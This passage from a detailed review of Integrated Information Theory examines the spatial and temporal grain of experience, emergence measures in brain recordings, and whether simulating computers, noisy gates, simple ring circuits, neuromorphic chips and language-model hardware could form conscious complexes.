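The time step with the highest Φ, which is the one that matters under IIT's rule, was either the shortest or the longest tested, depending on the method. Φ was generally lower under anaesthesia but followed the same trends, so this time step did not change when the flies lost consciousness.

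The peak at 5 milliseconds appears only in the ratio, which identifies the time step at which anaesthesia makes the most difference. Taking a ratio may cancel errors that affect both conditions, but IIT does not require this ratio to be at its maximum. The peak is also shallow. On the fitted curve, the logarithm of the ratio rises only from 0.43 at 1 millisecond to 0.49 at the peak. The measured values seem to peak later, between 8 and 16 milliseconds.

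Leung and Tsuchiya note that 5 milliseconds lies between two timescales. Signals take a few milliseconds to travel between connected neurons, and electrical recordings from flies' eyes suggest that flicker becomes indistinguishable from steady light when each flash lasts about 18 milliseconds. A peak could therefore reflect how long signals take to travel rather than the timescale of a fly's experience, if flies have any. In the simulations, Φ peaked at 10 steps because that was the delay the researchers built in.

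Leung and Tsuchiya write that, to their knowledge, their work is the first to apply IIT directly to this question. *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, an earlier analysis of the same recordings, used a single time step of 4 milliseconds. Another earlier study calculated a substitute for Φ across timescales in infants' brain recordings, but most of the values were negative, and negative values have no clear meaning in IIT.

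### Emergence in human brain recordings

Studies of human brains have compared scales using measures of emergence instead of φs. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) uses a version of Hoel's EI, averaged over the dimensions of a description. Its data are functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track changes in blood oxygen, from 830 people watching the same film clip. The researchers reduced each scan from about 140,000 values to 100, then trained a neural network to compress those 100 values further and predict the next scan while keeping EI high.

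During the film, causal emergence was highest when the network compressed the whole brain's activity into a single number, to which visual regions contributed most. With 27 numbers, the network's predictions stayed accurate for longer but emergence was negative, which the researchers suggest may be a sign of overfitting. In 50 people at rest, emergence peaked at seven numbers, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that the main contributions came from many parts of the brain.

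The single number is unlikely to describe the brain at the scale that matters for experience under IIT. Someone watching a film sees faces, colours and movement, and IIT requires a matching structure among the brain's units. If the brain's only intrinsic unit were the one described by that number, the experience could have only one component. fMRI also tracks changes over seconds, which is too slow to compare time steps of 5 and 30 milliseconds.

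Measurement error may also have raised the emergence scores. In the same paper's simulation of flocking birds, emergence increased when the researchers added errors to the observations and decreased when they made the birds' own movements more random. A noisier scanner could therefore make a brain seem more emergent.

Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, compared waking with anaesthesia using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp. Of their 14 volunteers, four received propofol, five xenon and five ketamine. The researchers estimated activity in 46 brain regions, then searched for coarser descriptions of that activity with two to nine dimensions.

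For each description, they calculated the dynamical dependence, which is how much the past activity of the 46 regions helps predict the description's future once its own past is known. A low value means the description is nearly self-contained, much as in informational closure.

The volunteers given propofol or xenon later reported no experiences, apart from one vague report after xenon. Those given ketamine reported dream-like experiences. Dynamical dependence fell at all eight scales under propofol and xenon, although it should have risen if self-contained patterns were a sign of consciousness. Under ketamine it rose at all eight. Milinkovic and colleagues warn against treating the amount of emergence as a measure of consciousness. They also found that the patterns under propofol and xenon varied more from one search to the next, which they interpret as fragmentation.

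Slow waves may explain part of this result. Propofol and xenon strengthen a slow rhythm in which groups of neurons alternate between activity and silence. Such a large-scale rhythm could be easy to predict from its own past even without conscious experience.

The groups were small, and the main statistical tests compared 100 repeated searches of each person's data. Such tests show reliable differences within these volunteers but provide less evidence about other people. When the researchers compared the drugs' effects using each volunteer as one data point, only xenon and ketamine differed significantly.

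The study gives no reason to favour any one scale, because each drug shifted dynamical dependence in the same direction at every scale. All the descriptions were much coarser than minicolumns. The models fitted to the EEG typically used the previous 8 to 20 samples, or about 30 to 80 milliseconds of activity. At this grain, the next state of brain activity therefore depends on more than the current state, so IIT's formulas do not directly apply.

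### Synergy and better estimators

Synergy, the information that parts provide only together, seems to change in the opposite direction. Milinkovic and colleagues cite earlier work that found more synergistic emergence in wakefulness than in states of reduced consciousness. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reviews fMRI studies in which synergy between pairs of regions was highest in the association cortex, which combines different kinds of information. A related measure of integrated information was lower in people who had lost consciousness through brain injury.

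One kind of emergence therefore falls when consciousness is lost, while another can rise, and neither is φs. The synergy studies analysed pairs of regions because the calculation was impractical for larger groups. They show which regions work together, but not whether the units of experience are regions, minicolumns or neurons.

A faster method exists for large systems. It takes the information that a large-scale feature carries about its own future and subtracts the information that each part carries about that future. It often misses emergence because, when several parts carry the same information, it subtracts that information several times. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct this error in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*.

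Suppose a feature carries 1 bit about its own future, and ten brain regions all carry the same 0.3 bits about it:

- old estimate = 1 − (10 × 0.3) = −2 bits
- corrected estimate = −2 + (9 × 0.3) = 0.7 bits

The older method detects no emergence because it subtracts the shared 0.3 bits ten times instead of once. A negative result from this method is therefore weak evidence that a large brain network has no emergent features. Sas and colleagues tested their correction on simulated and real flocking, not on brain data. The corrected method could show whether a chosen feature of a brain is emergent, but it would not compare φ between grains.

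### Recordings closer to single neurons

*Single-cell resolution functional networks during unconsciousness are segregated into spatially intermixed modules* examines brain activity at a scale closer to those relevant to IIT. The researchers recorded about 10,000 neurons across several cortical regions in awake, sleeping and anaesthetised mice. During sleep and anaesthesia, the neurons' networks were more divided into modules, but only at the scale of individual cells. Neurons from different modules were spatially mixed, so a coarser recording may have blurred the modules together.

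This finding may be a problem for the minicolumn conjecture, because a minicolumn is also a group of neighbouring neurons. If neurons that work together are scattered among others, compact columns may not be the units with the highest φs. But the study measured functional networks rather than integrated information, and the scale at which unconsciousness is easiest to detect is not necessarily the scale of experience.

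Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice*, use machine learning to infer causal variables at several scales from similarly detailed recordings. They criticise IIT for focusing on a single scale. But evidence that several scales contribute to brain activity would not refute IIT, because IIT already holds that many scales matter to how the brain works.

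### Experienced time and the time step

If the brain has a time step of 30 milliseconds, IIT still has to explain experiences that seem to last much longer, including the nested durations that Singhal and colleagues describe.

IIT's answer is the one-way chain of neurons mentioned earlier, described in *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2025). As Barrett and colleagues explain, dividing a run of neighbouring neurons in two always loses information about what the run will do next. Each run therefore contributes to the structure that IIT identifies with the experience. A set of neurons with a gap in it adds nothing to what its separate runs contribute.

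A chain of five neurons contains 15 unbroken runs: five single neurons, four pairs, three groups of three, two groups of four and the whole chain. Each shorter run lies inside a longer one. Because signals travel in only one direction, the neurons that influence a run differ from those it influences. IIT associates this asymmetry with the feeling that time flows.

Because all 15 runs are present at once, an experience could contain short durations within longer ones even if the brain has a single time step. But if each link in the chain represented 30 milliseconds, a three-second musical phrase would need about 100 links. A one-way chain also has no feedback, so its φs is zero and it could contribute to experience only as part of a larger system.

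Marshall and colleagues allow units of different grains in one system, so slower units might represent longer durations. But they also write that "only one time scale matters intrinsically", and they do not explain how that one scale would account for the experience of a melody.

The chain account also weakens the argument for a time step of 30 milliseconds. If the connections between neurons determine how long something feels, the shortest gap people can notice need not equal the time step.

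### How experiments could test the grain

The experiments most often cited in support of IIT do not test its claim about grain. Barrett and colleagues say that the brain's response to magnetic pulses supports both a "weak" version of IIT, which looks for brain measures that accompany consciousness, and the "strong" version, which identifies experience with IIT's mathematical structure. The prediction about unfelt changes comes from the strong version.

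In 2025, a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial test of IIT and global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on predictions that would tell them apart. The predictions concerned where the cortex represents conscious contents, how long the activity lasts and which areas synchronise. They did not depend on whether the units of experience are neurons or minicolumns.

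A direct test of grain would compare physical changes of equal size, only some of which switch a unit on or off. Suppose again that a minicolumn is on when it produces more than 10 spikes in 30 milliseconds. On some trials, an experimenter adds four spikes to a minicolumn that would have produced 12, so it stays on. On others, the experimenter adds them to one that would have produced 8, so it switches on. If the conjecture is right, only the second change can alter the experience directly.

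Both kinds of trial are necessary because some changes could be too small to notice under any theory. The conjecture would lose support if a person felt both changes equally well, or if their ability to feel them depended on the number of added spikes and not on whether the minicolumn switched.

Relying on people's reports makes the test harder to interpret. Extra spikes could affect a person's answer without passing through the conscious system, so the person might guess correctly without feeling anything. The spikes could also switch another unit a moment later. Experimenters would need to score people's guesses, ask them what they felt, and exclude trials in which other units switched. Stimulation can be more precise in animals, but they cannot describe their experience.

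Researchers could also test whether the best time step changes between waking and sleep. *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states* (2025) reports that in deep sleep and deep anaesthesia, cortical networks alternate between active and silent states at frequencies up to about four cycles a second. A longer time step might suit this activity better, but the slower rhythm could produce that result even if it were unrelated to experience. A better test would be to wake people repeatedly from the same stage of sleep and compare the times when they had been dreaming with those when they had not.

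Noise could also affect the result. In Mayner and colleagues' analysis of two AND gates, the amount of randomness determined whether the gates or their macro unit had the higher φs. Randomness in a brain recording comes partly from the neurons, partly from unrecorded inputs and partly from the equipment. Using a different electrode could therefore change which grain appears to have the highest φs.

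Even a clear negative result would count mainly against the grain being tested. If people could feel changes that left every minicolumn in the same state, a defender of IIT could say that the true units are neurons, or that a minicolumn counts as on at 15 spikes instead of 11. To test IIT itself, its proponents would have to commit to a grain and a definition of its states before seeing the results, and explain why φs should be highest at that grain.

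## What the measures say about chips and the programs they run

In 2014, Tononi and Koch rejected the functionalist view that a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a brain would be conscious. They argued that a computer simulating a brain does not gain the brain's causal powers, just as a computer simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. To find out whether the computer is conscious, a researcher would have to analyse its physical components, such as its transistors.

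Tononi and Koch suspected, without calculating Φ, that a computer would break down into many tiny complexes with very little Φ, at the very short timescale of its clock, the signal that sets when its circuits update. They based this on the fact that each component of a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few. If they are right, the hardware fixes the grain of any experience in the machine, whether the machine is simulating a brain or adding up a spreadsheet.

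The comparison with a star partly assumes its conclusion, because it treats consciousness as being like gravity, which a simulation doesn't produce. Functionalists think consciousness is more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator does perform.

### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

A decade later, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested the conjecture on two systems small enough to analyse. One is a target system of four on/off units, P, Q, R and S, and the other is a basic stored-program computer that simulates it.

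*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the computer works. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation. Other registers store the target's transition table as a program. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among stored values, uses the current state to look up the next one. Buffers hold the result until the clock lets the data registers change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the target indefinitely.

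| | Target system PQRS | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| Is the whole system a complex? | yes | no, its φs is 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex (ibits) | 391.25 | 6 or less |

The figure of 391.25 ibits comes from *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of ways to assess consciousness in AI.

Findlay and colleagues then had the same computer simulate a different system, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that can in principle carry out any computation. WXYZ has a very different cause-effect structure from PQRS. The computer needs only a different program to simulate it, and the computer's own complexes stay small and much alike. According to IIT, then, two systems that do the same thing can differ in experience, and one machine can do very different things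 with little change in experience.

Marshall and colleagues report that the result holds across the system's states. They argue from the design that it also holds for larger computers of this kind, because adding memory and circuits lets the machine simulate bigger targets without removing the features that break it up. Nobody has calculated φs for a commercial processor, which has billions of transistors.

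### Why the simulation is not a coarser grain of the computer

Every eight updates, the four data registers hold the values that P, Q, R and S would hold. If the registers counted as four macro units with a time step of eight updates, their macro table would be the same as the table of PQRS. They would then have the same φs, and the simulation would be conscious after all.

Marshall and colleagues say this fails because the computer's intrinsic units do not correspond to the functions it performs, and because bottlenecks in its design prevent it from forming a complex with high Φ. The rules for macro units in *Intrinsic units* show how both reasons apply.

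Suppose a researcher treats each register as its own macro unit and leaves everything else in the background. The registers affect one another only through the multiplexer and the buffers. Under the rules, a background unit can carry signals for only one macro unit, so a shared multiplexer can serve at most one register, and the researcher has to replace the other registers' signals with noise. Cutting those registers' outputs then makes no difference, so φs for the four-register system is zero.

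The researcher could instead put the supporting circuits inside the macro units, but a circuit that all four registers need could belong to only one unit. More importantly, the constituents of each macro unit must form an integrated system on their own. The clock and the stored program affect the registers, but the registers don't affect either of them. The constituents of a unit that combined a register with the clock or the program would therefore have a φs of zero, and IIT would not allow that unit.

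The verdict on computers depends mostly on this requirement. Marshall and colleagues defend it by saying that nobody should be able to build an integrated system out of components that lack integration. The requirement is recent, however. The 2018 rules let a multiplexer share a box with the register it feeds, although the computer might still have scored badly because those rules also allowed cuts inside the box.

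A functionalist can point out that the registers do influence one another. If an experimenter switches P′ from outside, Q′ may take a different value eight updates later, exactly as Q would in the target. By IIT's own interventionist standard, this is a real causal connection. According to IIT, however, the connection exists for the experimenter but is not one of those through which the computer acts on itself as a whole.

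### The case for the program

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents a framework for classifying objections to AI consciousness. It counts IIT as one because the theory ties causal power to physical connections, not to what runs virtually at a higher level. One illustration uses three machines, each with three on/off units, that differ only in their wiring. They share the same diagram of global states. Each machine stays in its current state when the input is off and moves to the next state in a cycle of eight when the input is on.

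With the input on, every state of each machine leads to a unique next state, so all three have an EI of 3 bits. EI depends only on which states lead to which. φs also depends on what each unit contributes to those transitions, because the cuts are made between units. It can therefore differ among machines with the same EI.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* describes IIT as "intrinsic causal-structure functionalism". The label fits in one respect, since IIT, like ordinary functionalism, defines an experience by causes and effects, regardless of whether the units are neurons or transistors. The two theories differ in which causes and effects count.

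Ordinary functionalism also faces a problem, because what a circuit computes seems to depend on how someone reads its voltages. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if a high voltage means "on", but OR if it means "off". A functionalist who identifies consciousness with a computation has to explain which one the gate really performs, since experience can hardly depend on an engineer's labels. IIT avoids the problem because swapping the labels leaves φs unchanged.

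*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) looks for a way to define what a system computes without an outside interpreter, in order to repair functionalism. It leaves open whether a stored-program computer would qualify. If it did, a computational functionalist could accept IIT's requirement that consciousness be intrinsic and still attribute consciousness to a program. Otherwise, this kind of functionalism would agree with IIT about ordinary computers.

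The work on closure by Rosas and colleagues gives another reason to treat software as a real level. In the computer simulating PQRS, the values of the four data registers at the start of a cycle are enough to predict their values at the end. Knowing the states of the other 113 units would not improve the prediction, as long as the program in memory and the timing of the cycle stay fixed. The simulated system is therefore a self-contained level of the running machine. Under a different program, the same four starting values could produce different values at the end of the cycle.

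The original theory of causal emergence also scores the hardware higher than the program. A table for four on/off units lists four next values for each of 16 states, which takes 64 bits to store. If the memory simply holds those bits, the hardware description has an EI of at least 64 bits from the memory alone. No description with four on/off units can have an EI above 4 bits. The program scores lower here because it has so few states, whereas in IIT it scores lower because its parts are not integrated.

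### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) argues against Tononi and Koch's position with a thought experiment popularized by the philosopher David Chalmers. Tiny robots replace the neurons in a person's brain one at a time. Each robot sends its neuron's incoming signals to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back its output. When two connected neurons have both been replaced, the connection between them moves into the software too. The brain's physical feedback loops gradually disappear, but the person behaves exactly as before.

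As chips replace a brain's neurons one by one, consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or persist. Functionalists say it persists. Shanahan thinks IIT implies that it fades as Φ falls. IIT also allows sudden changes, because a single replacement could stop the remaining neurons from being the complex with the highest Φ among overlapping systems.

Shanahan then supposes that the person is Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. The resulting "Twin Tononi" goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Someone then shows him that his neurons are inactive and that a computer produces everything he says. He can refuse to believe the evidence, accept that he is not conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Tononi and Koch call their own consciousness the one fact they are certain of, and the twin would say the same. Shanahan concludes that the twin would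 give up the objection.

Shanahan adds a wager in which Tononi could earn $10,000 by agreeing to be replaced by the simulation. Someone would torture the simulation, and Tononi would then get his own brain back with no memory of it. If IIT is right, nobody would feel any pain. Shanahan doubts that even a poor and committed believer in IIT would agree. He is probably right, but the refusal would be weak evidence against the theory, because a person who thought IIT 95 per cent likely to be true would still have good reason to turn down a 5 per cent chance of torture.

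Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. People do not learn that they are conscious by measuring their own Φ. Tononi and his twin make the same claims, and Shanahan says matching chains of cause and effect produce those claims, with Φ playing no part. If so, it is hard to see how one of them knows he is conscious while the other is mistaken.

A defender of IIT can argue that the causal chains match only at the level of the program. In the brain, neurons act on one another directly, while in the computer every influence passes through shared circuits. According to IIT, the physical structure that produces Tononi's words is his experience, and his computer twin's words come from a different structure. This explains how the twin could be wrong, but it doesn't give Tononi any way to tell that he isn't the twin.

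The problem also affects the evidence for IIT. Tononi and Koch accept that, over a limited number of steps, a network without feedback can behave identically to one with feedback. The network without feedback would have a Φ of zero. In 2019, critics used this fact to argue that if two systems give the same reports in every experiment, no experiment based on reports can show that only one of them is conscious. They called this the unfolding argument. Tononi and Koch's approach is to test IIT in healthy people, whose reports they trust, and then extend it to machines. This is reasonable, but it assumes that reports are a good guide to consciousness in brains and a poor one in computers.

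Shanahan does not claim to have refuted IIT or established functionalism. He thinks people will have to meet human-level AI before they can decide whether to treat it as conscious.

### What happens when gates are almost perfectly reliable

Findlay and colleagues used deterministic units for both the target, PQRS, and the computer. Under the revised formula of Mayner and colleagues, both have a φs of zero, so PQRS would be no more conscious than the computer, and the contrast between 391.25 ibits and 6 would disappear. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to both the target and the computer in future comparisons.

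Real gates occasionally make mistakes, so their φs need not be exactly zero. For a single unit that holds its state with probability *p*, Mayner and colleagues give:

- revised φs = the smaller of *p* × log₂(2*p*) and −log₂ *p*

The first term is the 2023 value. If the unit has a small probability *e* of failing to hold its state, then *p* is 1 − *e* and the second term is about 1.44*e*. The values below are calculated from this formula.

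| Chance of an error at each update | φs, 2023 formula (ibits) | φs, revised formula (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.98 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in a billion | almost 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Even the error rate in the last row is too high for a modern chip. A memory cell with that error rate, updating three billion times a second, would fail about three times a second, and no computer could work with such cells. The revised φs of a real cell would therefore be even lower than the last row shows.

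Some reliable systems could score higher than this under the revised formula. If units make errors independently, their differentiation adds up, so a billion units that each have an error rate of one in a billion would together have about 1.44 ibits. A huge complex of reliable gates could therefore exist if the gates were suitably connected. The main obstacle for ordinary computers is their wiring.

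### Whether the gate is the right place to stop

A gate consists of transistors, and each transistor consists of many atoms. The search that Albantakis and colleagues describe covers these finer grains too. Findlay and colleagues start from gate-like units, so their 24 complexes are those of a model that assumes those units.

Gates may not qualify as units. In a typical logic gate, the input voltages control the transistors, and the output has almost no effect back on the inputs. If the influence runs only one way, the gate's parts together have a φs of zero, and the rule that excludes the simulated PQRS also excludes the gate. A common type of memory cell is more likely to qualify, because it consists of two inverters that drive each other. The intrinsic units of a chip might therefore be a mixture of memory cells, single transistors and smaller pieces of matter.

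Analyzing the computer at a finer scale would probably not make it count as a single system. A gate diagram does leave out some of the ways its parts affect one another. For example, they share a power supply, so a burst of switching in one place can slightly lower the voltage in another. These influences could raise the φs of the whole chip above zero, but they are weak, and φs is determined by the cut across which the parts affect one another least.

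Coarser groupings are harder to dismiss, because a macro unit can have more alternatives than its constituents. A loop of two gates shows how large the effect can be. At each update, gate A turns on if B was off, and gate B copies A. Starting with both off, the pair goes through four states and returns to the first:

- both off → only A on → both on → only B on → both off

Suppose each gate makes an error with a small probability *e*. Neither gate affects its own next state, so each alone has a φs of zero. Under the revised formula, the pair has a φs of about 2.9*e* ibits, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ ibits at an error rate of one in a billion. This tiny value is still above zero, so the pair qualifies as a macro unit.

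Now define the macro unit as on only when both gates are on, and suppose it is currently off. Ignoring the rare errors, two of the three "off" states lead to another "off" state and one leads to "on", while "on" always leads to "off". By IIT's averaging rule, "off" has a one-in-three chance of leading to "on", and the average chance of "on" is one in six. On the cause side, there is a 0.6 probability that the unit was on before, and being on raises the chance of "off" from an average of 5/6 to 1:

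- effect: 1/3 × log₂[(1/3) / (1/6)] = 0.333
- cause: 0.6 × log₂[1 / (5/6)] = 0.158

Differentiation is higher than both, so the macro unit's φs is 0.158 ibits, more than 50 million times that of the two gates. Under the 2023 formula, the gates would have had a much higher φs than the macro unit, at about 2 ibits.

The macro unit has alternative next states because of how it is described. Anyone who knew the states of both gates could predict its next state almost perfectly, but IIT counts it as unpredictable because, from the system's own perspective, a macro unit has no internal structure. If the gates never made errors, the pair would have a φs of zero and could not form a macro unit, but an error rate of one in a billion, or even one in a trillion, is enough to give it 0.158 ibits.

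The example has no definite winner either. Three definitions tie, because the value is the same whichever of the three states the pair is not currently in counts as "on". A definition that covers several time steps might have a higher value.

Some small loops in a reliable chip could form macro units with far more integrated information than the chip's gates have, so the revised formula does not show that reliable chips have practically none. But this does not change the result for the simulated PQRS. However noisy the gates are, the clock receives no input from the registers, so any proposed unit that contains both still fails.

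### A simple ring with enormous integrated information

Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that very simple digital circuits can have arbitrarily high Φ under the 2023 version of IIT. The circuit is a ring of *N* gates. At each step, a gate takes as input its own state and the states of the next two gates clockwise, and turns on if an odd number of the three are on. *N* must be at least 8, and it must not be divisible by 3, which ensures that every state has exactly one possible predecessor.

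The proof has two parts. In every state, the φs of the whole ring is greater than 4, while that of any smaller set of its gates is less than 4. The ring therefore beats all its parts. When all the gates are on, the ring's Φ also has a minimum that grows with its size:

- Φ ≥ 2^⌊*N*²/8⌋ × 2^(−*N*) / (2*N*) − 1

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bound is about 9 ibits for 13 gates, 27 million for 20 gates and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40 gates. AI assistants wrote most of the detailed proofs, and the proof-checking program Lean verified both theorems.

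Φ grows so fast because any run of three or more neighbouring gates counts as a mechanism with its own cause and effect. In a large ring, hundreds of these runs pass through the same gate. IIT adds a term to Φ for every set of overlapping runs, and the number of sets doubles with each additional run.

Mayeux's result undermines the reason Tononi and Koch gave for their conjecture. Each gate in the ring receives signals from three gates and sends them to three, however large the ring is, so having few connections does not by itself break a circuit into tiny complexes. The later papers offer a better explanation for ordinary computers, which is that they have bottlenecks and a modular design.

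Engineers could build a 40-gate ring from standard components and put it in a corner of an ordinary processor. Under the 2023 formula, the ring by itself would have vastly more Φ than PQRS, regardless of what programs ran on the rest of the processor. If the formula is right, a trivial circuit could be intensely conscious, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the formula.

The revised formula, which Mayeux does not discuss, seems to remove the problem only while the ring is deterministic, because its φs is then zero. If each gate makes an error with a small probability *e*, Mayner and colleagues' formula gives the whole ring of *N* gates a φs of about 1.44*eN*, while a set of *m* of its gates can have at most 1.44*em*, so the whole ring still has a higher φs than any smaller set. For 40 gates with an error rate of one in a billion, the ring's φs would be only 6 × 10⁻⁸ ibits.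 Its Φ would presumably remain enormous, because Mayner and colleagues changed the formula for φs and not the one for Φ.

A coarser description of the ring might still score higher than the gate-level one, as happens with the two-gate loop. Mayeux compares the ring only with smaller sets of the same gates at the same time step. The proof therefore shows that the ring has a definite border under the 2023 formula, but IIT also requires a definite grain. If the whole ring were a single on/off macro unit, it would have a very simple structure and very little Φ.

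### Brain-like hardware

IIT does not rule out conscious machines. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) reports that Tononi and Koch expected an electronic device with connections and dynamics like a brain's to be conscious.

Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some features of nervous systems, is the obvious candidate. Its many small circuits work in parallel and signal one another when something happens, without passing everything through a central processor. Marshall and colleagues propose modelling such a machine while it simulates a known target. They suggest that it might have almost no cause-effect structure, a rich one unrelated to the target's, or a rich one that resembles the target's. They have not yet done the calculation. A machine without the bottlenecks that break up an ordinary computer is also harder to analyse, because it requires the full search.

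Some neuromorphic chips are digital and use one shared circuit to update many artificial neurons in turn, which brings back a bottleneck. Chips with a separate analogue circuit for each neuron come closer to what Tononi and Koch had in mind. Their electrical noise could even raise their score under the revised formula, which gives higher values to moderately unpredictable systems.

### Language models on ordinary processors

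A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each prediction is usually a one-way pass through the layers of an artificial neural network, and the result becomes part of the input to the next pass. Since IIT assigns zero Φ to networks without feedback, this design might seem to determine whether such a model is conscious.

In IIT, whether a computer is conscious depends on whether its physical circuits form a complex, and at what grain, not on the design of its software. A model's layers and connections are mostly numbers in memory, which the processor fetches and multiplies. Adding feedback at every layer or making the model more capable would therefore make the same chip no more likely to count as conscious.

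The evidence is indirect for the processors that run most language models. These chips carry out thousands of calculations at once, so they have less of a bottleneck than the 117-unit computer. But their circuits share memory, instructions and clock signals that largely run one way. If Findlay and colleagues' reasoning extends to these processors, a chip running a language model contains many small complexes, none of which corresponds to the model.

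Some of those small complexes might have more Φ than expected, as Mayeux's ring suggests, but they would still not be the language model. A company's processors often handle requests from many people together, and a single large model may be spread over several chips. So there is no reason to expect a complex in that hardware to have the same border as one conversation, or as the program that users think they are talking to.
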